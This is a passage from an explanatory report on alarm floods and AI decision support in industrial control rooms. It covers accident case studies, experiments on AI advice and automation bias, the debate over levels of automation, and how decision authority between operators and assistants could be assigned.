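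The other four recommendations concerned future aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. It also asked for design standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and for the FAA to then require such systems on airliners. The Airbus A380 already ranked its messages this way, which helped the crew of Qantas flight 32.

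Ranking alerts does not always make the cause clear. The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The MAX's automation kept acting on a false reading, whereas the A330's autopilot disconnected after the airspeed probes became blocked, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft and work out why. French investigators found that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not help the crew to diagnose the blockage quickly or connect it with the right procedure. The investigators recommended that Europe's regulator study whether such events needed a dedicated warning.

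### The 2003 blackout

Automation can also surprise operators by failing silently. At 14.14 on 14 August 2003, a software fault stopped the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, from processing new alarms. The system produced no message about the failure, and the operators' screens continued to show the network.

A joint American and Canadian task force reconstructed what followed. At 14.27 a major power line tripped and came back into service. When a neighbouring company telephoned to ask about it, FirstEnergy's operators found no alarm and concluded that nothing had happened. Between 15.05 and 15.41, three major lines failed after sagging into trees. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The alarm system should have reported all three failures, but the operators received no alarms.

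People outside the control room had some of the information the operators lacked. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the server running the alarm software had failed, and they restarted it at 15.08. Their checks showed the programs were running again, so they thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. Other companies and the regional grid coordinator also called about unusual readings, but the operators struggled to reconcile these with their own system, which seemed quiet.

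The operators began to realise at about 15.42 that their computers were not working properly, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. At 16.06 another important line failed, and the disturbance spread across the region within minutes. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The task force thought that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before the 16.06 failure might have prevented the wider collapse.

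The frozen alarms were one of several causes. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and did not understand how vulnerable its network was that day, and the regional coordinator had problems with its own monitoring software. But the operators would probably have checked the network more closely and taken the telephone calls more seriously if they had known the alarms were not working.

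The operators had taken the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, as Meyer's theory predicts for an alarm system that rarely misses a fault. This was reasonable on an ordinary day, because it was usually true. But once the alarm software had stopped, the alarm list stayed quiet whether the network was healthy or failing. North American grid standards now require control rooms to have a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed.

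## Do alarm filters and AI assistants help during a flood?

Alarm filters can remove many of the alarms in a flood, and AI assistants can help people handle a single fault faster, but there is little evidence that either improves the outcome of a flood. In the most direct test, researchers in Turin and Dublin gave people AI advice in three simulated emergencies. The advice sped people up in the two simple emergencies but made no clear difference in the third, an alarm flood.

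The available tools range from alarm reviews done years in advance to instructions on what the operator should do next. A tool that automates more of the operator's decisions can save more work, but any tool that filters what the operator sees can also hide a real fault.

### Filtering the alarms

In alarm rationalisation, a team makes all the decisions before a flood starts. The team may delete an alarm that looks redundant but isn't. For example, it might remove the low-pressure alarm downstream of a pump because the low-flow alarm already covers a pump failure. If the flow sensor later sticks at a normal reading, the pump can fail without any alarm.

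Delays and deadbands filter out brief or small crossings of an alarm limit. They work well against chattering alarms but do little about the rest of a flood. In the earlier example, a failed pump caused 228 alarms, of which 108 were repeats from chattering, so removing every repeat would still leave 120.

A delay also leaves the operator less time to respond. If a pump trips 90 seconds after reaching its alarm limit, a 30-second delay takes away a third of that time. An intermittent fault may also never last long enough to trigger the alarm. With the same delay, a loose connection that interrupts a signal for ten seconds at a time would cause no alarms.

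Grouping puts related alarms under one heading, such as "cooling water system", which the operator can open to see the details. This suits floods because many of the alarms are related, as they were in the simulated floods at Sasol. Grouping by priority also helped the students at Louisiana State University. However, operators can miss a new fault if its alarm joins a group that is already flashing. For example, an operator who has decided that the cooling water alarms all come from a failed pump may stop opening that group and miss the alarm for a leak in the same system.

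Temporarily shelving an alarm is useful when a faulty sensor would otherwise keep setting it off throughout a flood. But a nuisance alarm may become the most important one a few hours later, and the operator on the next shift may not know it was shelved. A time limit on shelving and a visible list of shelved alarms reduce these risks.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are meaningless in the plant's current condition. A typical rule hides a pump's low-flow alarm whenever the pump is off. During a large trip, rules like this can remove dozens of alarms at once, which makes suppression the most powerful of these filters against floods.

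Whether alarm filters and AI assistants help depends on how accurately they track the plant's state. At both Milford Haven and Three Mile Island, operators had a misleading indication of a valve's position. A rule that suppressed alarms based on either indication could have hidden the alarms that contradicted it. A rule can also hide a second fault that has the same symptoms as the first. For example, low pressure is normal after a compressor trips, but a burst pipe also causes it.

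Removing alarms may also help less than operators expect. In the Halden experiment, software removed about three-quarters of the alarms. The crews liked the filtering but performed about the same as they did without it.

### Diagnosing the fault and recommending actions

More advanced tools are designed to identify what is happening. Flood-matching software compares the current flood with a library of past ones and shows the operator what caused the closest match. Some versions use sequence alignment, a method geneticists use to find similar stretches of DNA. It raises the similarity score when alarms occur in the same order and lowers it for gaps.

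Suppose the current flood began with a pump trip, low flow and high temperature, and a past flood began with a pump trip, low flow, low pressure and high temperature. If each match earns one point and each skipped alarm loses half a point, the score is 2.5 out of a possible 3. The software would suggest the past flood's cause.

This only works for faults that have happened before. If a new fault resembles an old one, the software may give the operator a familiar but wrong explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island made this mistake without such software. A flood with two causes is also hard to match, because the two sequences of alarms are mixed together.

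Diagnostic software tries to find the original cause even if the flood is new. The first alarm is not always the right answer, because a controller can compensate for the original fault until a measurement somewhere else crosses its limit. The software therefore needs a model of how faults spread through the plant. One type, a Bayesian network, calculates how probable each cause is given the alarms:

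probability of a cause ∝ how common the cause is × how likely it is to produce these alarms

Software that recommends actions also needs a value for the result of each action under each cause. It then recommends the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum over all causes of (probability of the cause × value of the action if that cause is right)

A hypothetical example shows how a filter can mislead such software. Flow has dropped, and in the past the cause was a failed pump 80 per cent of the time and a shut valve 20 per cent. A failed pump sets off a motor alarm in 90 per cent of cases, and a shut valve does so in 10 per cent. Starting the standby pump scores 100 points if the first pump has failed but loses 50 if the valve is shut, because the standby pump may overheat. Sending someone to check the valve scores 90 if the valve is shut and 20 if it is not.

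| | Software receives the motor alarm | Filter hides the motor alarm from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the pump has failed | 97% | 31% |
| Probability that the valve is shut | 3% | 69% |
| Expected value of starting the standby pump | 96 | −4 |
| Expected value of checking the valve | 22 | 68 |

The pump has failed in both columns. In the second, a filter has removed the motor alarm. The diagnostic software treats the missing alarm as evidence that the motor is healthy and sends someone to check a valve that is open. A plant that uses both tools should therefore give the diagnostic software the unfiltered alarms.

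### The Turin and Dublin experiment

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several of these ideas in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 volunteers had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers split them into four equal groups and analysed the results of 87.

| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice | People analysed |
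|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms | No | On paper | No | 22 |
| Coloured alarms | Yes | On paper | No | 23 |
| On-screen procedures | Yes | On screen | No | 21 |
| AI advice | Yes | On screen | Yes | 21 |

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between its alarm displays as one of colour. The plant had 80 alarms. High-priority alarms were red, medium ones orange and low ones yellow, while the plain-alarm group saw every alarm in white. The researchers call the coloured alarms "rationalised", but this was not rationalisation in the usual sense.

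After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each participant went through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and adjust the methanol pump in the meantime to hold the pressure.

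In the third scenario, the flood, a cooling control failed and the participant could not fix it from the control room. They were supposed to call a supervisor, who told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm. They then had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator was supposed to have repaired the cooling system.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI assistant combined two methods. An influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with actions and values added, identified the fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and then displayed a shortened procedure. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, suggested an exact setting for the valve or cooler. As a safety check, the assistant showed this setting only if it fell within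 the influence diagram's range of reasonable settings. Otherwise the participant saw only the range.

In the two simpler scenarios, the AI group reacted faster, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the second scenario, the AI group also set the controls more accurately, and the consequences for the plant were less serious.

Most of the improvement was in speed. Amazu and colleagues graded overall performance in these scenarios by recovery time, counting the fastest quarter of participants as "optimal" and the slower half as "poor". The AI group's error rate, the share who failed to recover the plant, did not differ significantly in either scenario, though almost everyone succeeded in the first one.

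The results during the flood were different. The table compares each group with the one before it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added support had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Support added | Significant differences in the flood | p-value for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms | Lower error rate, more alarms acknowledged and silenced, longer "response time", lower accuracy | 0.034 |
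| On-screen instead of paper procedures | Fewer alarms acknowledged | 0.555 |
| AI advice | More alarms acknowledged | 0.176 |

Colouring alarms by priority was the only support that significantly reduced failures. AI advice changed how many alarms people acknowledged, which is a poor measure of how well someone is coping.

The finding that people with coloured alarms were slower and less accurate is doubtful. Amazu and colleagues discuss the longer response time as a drawback, but in the flood they defined it as the time until the cooling system's temperature spiked, so a longer time was better. They measured accuracy as the distance from a fixed setting in the written procedure, although the best setting kept changing during the flood. People who adapted to the situation could therefore have scored worse than people who left the control near the fixed setting. They also filled in six missing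 accuracy values with zeros.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment was too small to show that the AI assistant doesn't help in a flood. With 21 people in each group and failure rates near 50 per cent, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 43 percentage points. An assistant that prevented one failure in five would be very valuable to a plant, but the researchers would probably not have detected an effect of that size.

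The evidence that coloured alarms help is also fragile, because the researchers report 96 tests, and about five would be significant by chance even if no support had any effect. They do not mention correcting for this. A simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the nine tests that compare plain and coloured alarms in the flood, the threshold would be 0.0056, and the p-value for the error rate is above it, at 0.034. By contrast, several of the AI group's gains in the simpler scenarios have p-values below 0.0005 and would remain significant after a correction for all 96 tests.

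Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success from the participants' behaviour. The two models gave different results for which support was best in the flood.

| Model | Plain alarms | Coloured alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

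Based on the first row, the researchers suggest that paper procedures with coloured alarms may work best in complex situations. In the second row, every addition appears to help a little. But the regression has only one coefficient for all four groups, which seems to treat them as steps on a scale from 1 to 4. Such a model could hardly show the second group doing best, even if it did. Neither row settles the question, and the estimated chance of success with AI advice is below one half in both.

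The flood scenario also differed from the others in ways besides its number of alarms. It always came last, when participants may have been more tired but also had more practice. It involved another part of the plant, required a phone call and could not be solved from the control room. Any of these differences could explain why the AI advice didn't help.

The researchers' notes from the sessions give some idea of what went wrong. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that during the flood, nobody concentrated only on the reactor alarm, although the supervisor had told them to. Several people in the AI group did not notice the AI's suggestions immediately, and some skipped important steps. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought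 they conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

The advice was also harder to follow during the flood. According to Abbas and colleagues, the recommended cooling setting went up and down continually, so the participant had to make constant, abrupt changes while dealing with the other alarms. Software can make such changes far more easily than a person can. An assistant designed for floods would have to give advice that people can keep up with, or make the adjustments itself.

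Another limitation is that the participants were students, who had less than an hour to learn the plant and so had few habits or expectations. An experienced operator might recognise the fault without help and gain less from the AI, or might be better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

### Workload and situation awareness

Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 of the participants in more detail, comparing people who had AI advice with people who had only the on-screen procedures. They used simulator records, questionnaires, eye-tracking glasses and smartwatches. Averaged over the three scenarios, the AI group was faster and more accurate, and rated its workload lower. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. In the flood, the AI group's accuracy dropped and its workload rose. Because this analysis uses data from the same experiment, it does not independently confirm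 the first.

The paper's abstract and conclusion report that situation awareness increased with the AI, but its results and discussion report that it decreased. The detailed results are the better guide because they give the questionnaire scores, which were lower for the AI group.

Even so, the scores may not show that people understood less. One of the questionnaires asks people to rate the situation and their own state of mind, and combines the answers as follows:

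awareness score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose an operator working without AI rates their understanding at 15, the demand at 12 and their supply of attention at 16. Their score is 19. With AI, the task is easier, so the demand falls to 10, but they also concentrate less, so their supply falls to 12. Their score drops to 17, although they understand the plant just as well.

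The other method had a more serious problem, which is that the two groups answered different kinds of questions, so their answers are not comparable. A researcher asked the questions during the scenario and rated the answers. People without AI had to say which of two alarms they should check first and why an alarm had sounded. According to Amazu and colleagues' description of the method, the AI group was asked what the assistant was suggesting and whether it was clear. Someone could understand the suggestion without knowing what was happening in the reactor, or the reverse.

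The experiment leaves open whether the AI group lost track of the plant. Eye tracking showed that people with AI advice made smaller and slower eye movements, and looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues take these measurements as possible signs of lower awareness, but people would also look around less if the assistant had already shown them the right information.

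The researchers also used the simulator's records to train a model that predicts when a participant is about to fail. They report that it was 95.8 per cent accurate in the flood. Participants received no warnings from it during the experiment, so it is not known whether a warning would have helped.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The AI gave good advice in the Turin and Dublin experiment, but real assistants will sometimes be wrong, and people tend to follow them anyway. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the automation didn't report it.

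Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an aid that told them about important events, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

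Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) measured how much harm wrong advice from an AI can do. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, they tested an AI that predicts which hospital patients are about to have an emergency. Woods had earlier worked with Sarter on automation surprises. The researchers describe the study for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

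450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real cases from intensive care and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk, with notes that highlighted the relevant vital signs, or with both. Good performance meant more concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and less for those who did not.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the score depends on the gap between participants' average concern for emergency patients and for other patients. Suppose these averages are 8 and 4 without AI, a gap of four points. At 100 per cent worse, the gap is zero and participants can't tell the two groups apart. At 120 per cent worse, they are slightly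 more concerned about the patients who are fine.

The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants did not reliably recognise when its predictions were wrong, and they lost their advantage on these cases, although people and AI with different strengths should in theory be able to correct each other. Adding notes with the relevant data to the predictions made no significant difference.

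*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with explanations. In this randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation.

An average can conceal losses like these. The midpoints of the ranges in the nurse study are a gain of 60 per cent and a loss of 108 per cent. At those values, an assistant that is clearly right in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the tenth would improve performance by 43 per cent on average. A hospital or plant that looked only at this figure would buy the assistant without knowing that in one case out of ten its staff could no longer recognise an emergency. Morey and his colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results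 separately for cases in which the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that since no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together have to be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly.

The nurse study is a limited guide to control rooms because nearly all the participants were students, there were only ten cases, and the largest gains and losses came from the most extreme predictions. Participants also reviewed records instead of looking after patients, so they couldn't go and check on the patient. An operator can often check an AI's diagnosis against a trend graph or by calling somebody in the plant. During a flood, though, there is much less time to do this, and a new combination of faults is most likely to mislead the AI.

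These experiments were also short. People may come to trust an assistant more over months of use, or start to ignore it, as they do with alarms that are usually false. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 took such changes into account. They separate the effect of an assistant into two parts:

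total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is how much the assistant changes a person's performance the first time they use it. The habituation effect is the difference in performance between a regular user and a first-time user. Suppose an assistant raises the share of correct responses by 10 percentage points at first, but after a year operators check its advice less and do 15 points worse than a newcomer would with the same assistant. The total effect is a loss of five points, but a two-hour simulator session would show only the initial gain.

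Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost an assistant with people who never had one. In a plant, this would show whether operators could still manage when the assistant fails, and would measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about in 1983.

### Assistants for power grids, nuclear plants and process plants

Many of the assistants that companies and researchers have built are for slower work than handling an alarm flood. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to reconfigure the network. It deals with overloads forecast for the next day, so staff have time to compare its suggestions and reject them. Good results from such a tool would not show that operators can use AI advice when several alarms arrive every minute.

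Nuclear researchers have studied emergencies more directly. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others, in which 32 graduate students used a tool that identifies the right procedure for an abnormal event. The tool reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. The students had passed a qualification test but were not licensed operators.

In 2022, Kang and Lee proposed a more automated system for the first stage of a nuclear emergency. It removed 95 per cent of the operator's tasks in their scenario tests, but that figure doesn't measure how well the operator handles the remaining tasks. The system follows fixed rules, so it can't adapt to an event its designers did not foresee.

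Language models could in principle do better with unforeseen events, because they can combine alarms, procedures and maintenance notes without a rule for each situation. Tests in small simulated plants don't show how they would cope with a large flood. In 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz tested AI agents in a simulated plant with 22 alarms, while Milford Haven had about 2,040.

A language model may also guess when it lacks information. Missing and false readings are common in an upset, and a confident guess about a valve's position could mislead an operator as badly as a faulty indicator. Plant staff can test for this before relying on an assistant by disconnecting sensors in a simulator and checking whether the assistant reports that it can't tell what is wrong.

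## Who should decide, the operator or the AI assistant?

Engineers broadly agree that operators should keep the decisions they have time to make well, and that automation should take the ones that can't wait for a person. The difficult decisions are those an operator could make on a quiet shift but not during an alarm flood. A flood is also when an AI assistant is most likely to face a combination of faults it hasn't been tested on.

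### Dividing up a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers the usual vocabulary for this choice. It divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For an overheating pump, an assistant might sort the alarms and name a blocked pipe as the most likely cause, but leave the operator to choose a response and carry it out. A protective trip does almost no analysis but chooses the action and carries it out.

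They described the degree of automation with a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. It runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. Four arrangements from this scale cover most proposals for control rooms.

| Arrangement | What the assistant does | What happens if the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Suggests an action, which the operator carries out | Nothing |
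| Action with consent | Prepares an action and carries it out once the operator approves | Nothing |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | The action goes ahead |
| Action without asking | Acts, and may report it afterwards | The action has already happened |

When designers choose whether an assistant needs the operator's consent or acts unless the operator vetoes it, they are deciding what happens when the operator doesn't respond. On a quiet shift, the operator reads every request, so the two designs work much the same. In an alarm flood, requests go unread. An assistant that needs consent then does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead without review.

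Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each option mainly by its effect on the person, including workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were wary of heavily automating risky decisions, except when a person would not have time to respond.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether results rose or fell as automation increased. A correlation of 1 means a result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

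| Result | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |

The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep up with the state of the system, so they are better prepared to take over.

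By this reasoning, even an assistant that only gives advice carries some risk, because recommending an action counts as automating the choice. An assistant that names the likely cause without recommending an action is safer.

The −0.90 correlation is uncertain because it comes from at most four experiments; at least two of the six did not measure performance after a failure. The method also counts whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, so a strong correlation shows a consistent direction, but the effect may still be small. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

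Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the pattern holds for professionals doing realistic work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four earlier simulator studies.

In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

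Two studies from 2002 tested software that automated written procedures to varying degrees. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how participants handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the software.

The second study used licensed crews, and *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) later reported it in full. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction that it would fall. The predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

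Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the assistant itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure software kept working, and an assistant that works properly ought to help with a broken valve.

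They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since crews reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

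The reply is right about the main point, because Jamieson and Skraaning's results are encouraging for assistants that work, but nobody in this dispute has shown how licensed crews cope with one that misleads them. The finding on situation awareness is also in doubt, because Tao (2021) found the reverse with highly automated nuclear emergency procedures. Operators performed well with less mental effort, but their situation awareness fell. Until somebody tests crews with a misleading assistant, plants would be safer assuming that the trade-off is real.

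### Do levels describe real work?

Jamieson and Skraaning's second objection is that a real control room has no single level of automation. They reanalysed a 1998 study in which experts had classed six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They tried to confirm the classes from the simulator's records by measuring how often and for how long controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences had been active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.

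Jamieson and Skraaning add examples from industry in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many ways that don't fit a single ranking. The airlines now let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

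This criticism applies to labels for a whole system, but the four arrangements still make sense for a single action. One assistant could start a standby pump without asking, need consent to cut the plant's throughput, and only advise on a shutdown. A plant can therefore assign decision authority separately for each action.

Some designers hope that operators will manage any level of automation if the screen shows clearly what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped with automation of individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that took over steps in a procedure, which is closer to what an AI assistant would do.

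### Is there time to say no?

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a simple calculation for power grids, railways and air traffic control:

latest time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes, and a power station needs nine minutes to change its output enough to prevent it. Somebody has to decide within six minutes. An operator can do so only if:

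wait before the operator reads the request + time to check it ≤ time left to decide

If eight alarms are already waiting and each takes the operator 49 seconds, the average from the training videos, a new request waits about six and a half minutes. The operator would open the power line request half a minute too late.

With the same queue and an action due in two minutes, the four arrangements work out as follows:

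- With advice only or consent, nothing happens by the deadline, and the operator reads the request four and a half minutes after it.
- With a veto, the action goes ahead on time, and the operator learns about it four and a half minutes later.
- Without asking, the action can happen immediately, and the operator again learns about it at six and a half minutes.

The veto in this example exists in name only. It may even be worse than no veto, because the assistant waits two minutes for a review that never takes place. Cummings and Mitchell's drone software allowed 30 seconds for an objection, which is less time than an operator in the training videos needed for an average alarm.

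Urgent requests could go to the front of the queue. The operator would then finish the current alarm, which takes about 25 seconds on average, and spend 49 seconds on the request. The total of 74 seconds fits within the two-minute deadline, but leaves a margin of only 38 per cent. The American Nuclear Society's standard for operator actions specifies 50 per cent at the design stage. A second urgent request right behind the first would be finished at 123 seconds, after the deadline. Each request moved to the front also delays every alarm behind it.

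Requests add work as well. Ten alarms in ten minutes take up 82 per cent of an operator's time. If an assistant offers a ready-made solution to four of them, and each solution takes 30 seconds to check, that share falls to 69 per cent. If the assistant also sends five requests about problems that have not yet set off an alarm, those requests may be useful, but they raise the share to 94 per cent.

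Having the operator approve the assistant's solutions saves time only to the extent that checking a solution is quicker than finding one. Checking a diagnosis carefully can take as long as making it, so much of the time saved may come from checking less carefully. Operators under pressure will tend to approve requests after only a glance, and the plant's records will still list each one as approved by a person.

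Mussi and colleagues describe a way to avoid the queue in railway operations, where controllers reschedule trains after delays. In the most automated version under study, software makes and carries out each change. Supervisors can adjust its rules when they have time to think, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the software steps in. The drawback is that nobody reviews individual decisions before they take effect.

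### Authority that shifts with workload

An operator who has time to review every request at noon may have no time to review any ten minutes later. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's bad results to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The alternative is to let authority shift during operation. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation, for instance when it detects that the operator is overloaded, while in adaptable automation the operator changes it.

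Adaptive automation gives help when the operator most needs it, but it also adds a mode that the operator has to track. Suppose an assistant normally acts only if the operator consents, but once more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. An operator sees a request to close a valve, disagrees, and ignores it, because ignoring a request has always meant that nothing happens. But the alarm rate has just passed the threshold, so the valve closes. The switch happens during a flood, when the operator is least likely to notice it.

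The assistant can also repeatedly take over tasks and hand them back, like a chattering alarm that keeps switching on and off. Suppose it takes over some tasks when the operator's utilisation passes 80 per cent, which lowers the load by 25 percentage points. If it returns them as soon as the load is below 80, the load rises again and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, it must keep the tasks until the load falls below 55 per cent, so that the operator can take them back without exceeding 80.

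Adaptable automation avoids surprise because operators know what they have switched on. But they have to remember to switch it on while busy, and they may wait too long. A reasonable compromise is to let operators hand over named tasks with one button and take them back the same way, and to have the assistant always interpret silence the same way for a given action. For example, if ignoring a request to close a valve means "no" on a quiet day, it should also mean "no" during an alarm flood.

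### What safety engineers already do

Process plants settled a version of this question long before AI assistants. When a hazard develops quickly and engineers understand it well, an automatic trip deals with it without an operator's approval. Likewise, if a power grid's frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds. People made these decisions too, but years in advance, with time to check them.

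For slower hazards, a plant can rely on an operator's response to an alarm, but only to a limited degree. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors, a plant can treat the alarm and response as a low-integrity function if together they reduce a risk by a factor of ten or less. If the plant claims a larger reduction, it has to treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and meet the much stricter standard for automatic trips.

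Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection. An alarm credited with a tenfold risk reduction cuts this to once every 100 years. If the target is once every 1,000 years, the plant needs another tenfold reduction, usually from an automatic trip. The two reductions multiply only if the alarm and the trip are independent. If they share a level sensor and it sticks, both fail.

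The errors of an AI assistant and the operator who checks it are not independent. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, people missed 3 per cent of events without an aid and 41 per cent when their aid failed to report them. Suppose an assistant misses ten events in every 100. An operator who checked as well as somebody working alone would miss about 0.3 of those ten, while one who checked as people with an aid did would miss 4.1, nearly 14 times as many. The participants were students in a laboratory, so the exact ratio won't carry over to a plant, but a safety case that multiplies the assistant's error rate by that of an operator working alone will underestimate the risk.

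An assistant that acts without asking isn't necessarily equivalent to a trip, which follows a fixed rule that engineers can test in full, takes the equipment to a state they know to be safe, and keeps it there. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without asking, but it relied on one sensor and kept moving the stabiliser. A machine-learning model is harder to test than either, because its answers in untried conditions don't follow from a rule anybody wrote. It fits most naturally between the ordinary controllers and the trips, where an independent layer can limit the damage if it is wrong.

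### Permission to hide alarms

An AI assistant that both proposes actions and filters alarms can hide the evidence that would have led the operator to veto a proposal, even if nobody intended this. Operators usually reject a proposed action because of some other reading or alarm. Parasuraman's scheme treats alarm filtering as the least worrying kind of automated work because it only handles information, which can be misleading in a control room.

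Hiding an alarm is also a decision that the operator never sees. If an assistant closes a valve, the diagram shows it closed, but if it wrongly hides an alarm, the alarm list looks the same as it would for a healthy plant. FirstEnergy's operators also had an alarm list that looked normal during a fault in 2003, because their alarm software had frozen.

For these reasons, a plant should grant permission to hide alarms separately from permission to act, even if one piece of software does both. The assistant should not be allowed to hide alarms that count towards the plant's safety case. HSE includes the device that announces the alarm as part of the protective function, so hiding such an alarm disables the function, and the plant can no longer claim credit for it in the safety case. The assistant can move other alarms to a second list, show how many are on it, and let the operator bring them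 back immediately. Regrouping and reordering alarms are safer still, because the operator can find every alarm without the assistant's help.

### Matching authority to the case

The table applies these considerations to seven typical decisions. It is an inference from the evidence, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. "Well tested" means the plant has tried the assistant in a simulator on this kind of event, including with false and missing readings.

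| Decision | Time to decide | Reversible? | Testing of the AI | Operator's load | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a compressor before it damages itself | Seconds | Yes, at a cost | Not relevant | Any | Independent automatic trip, without AI |
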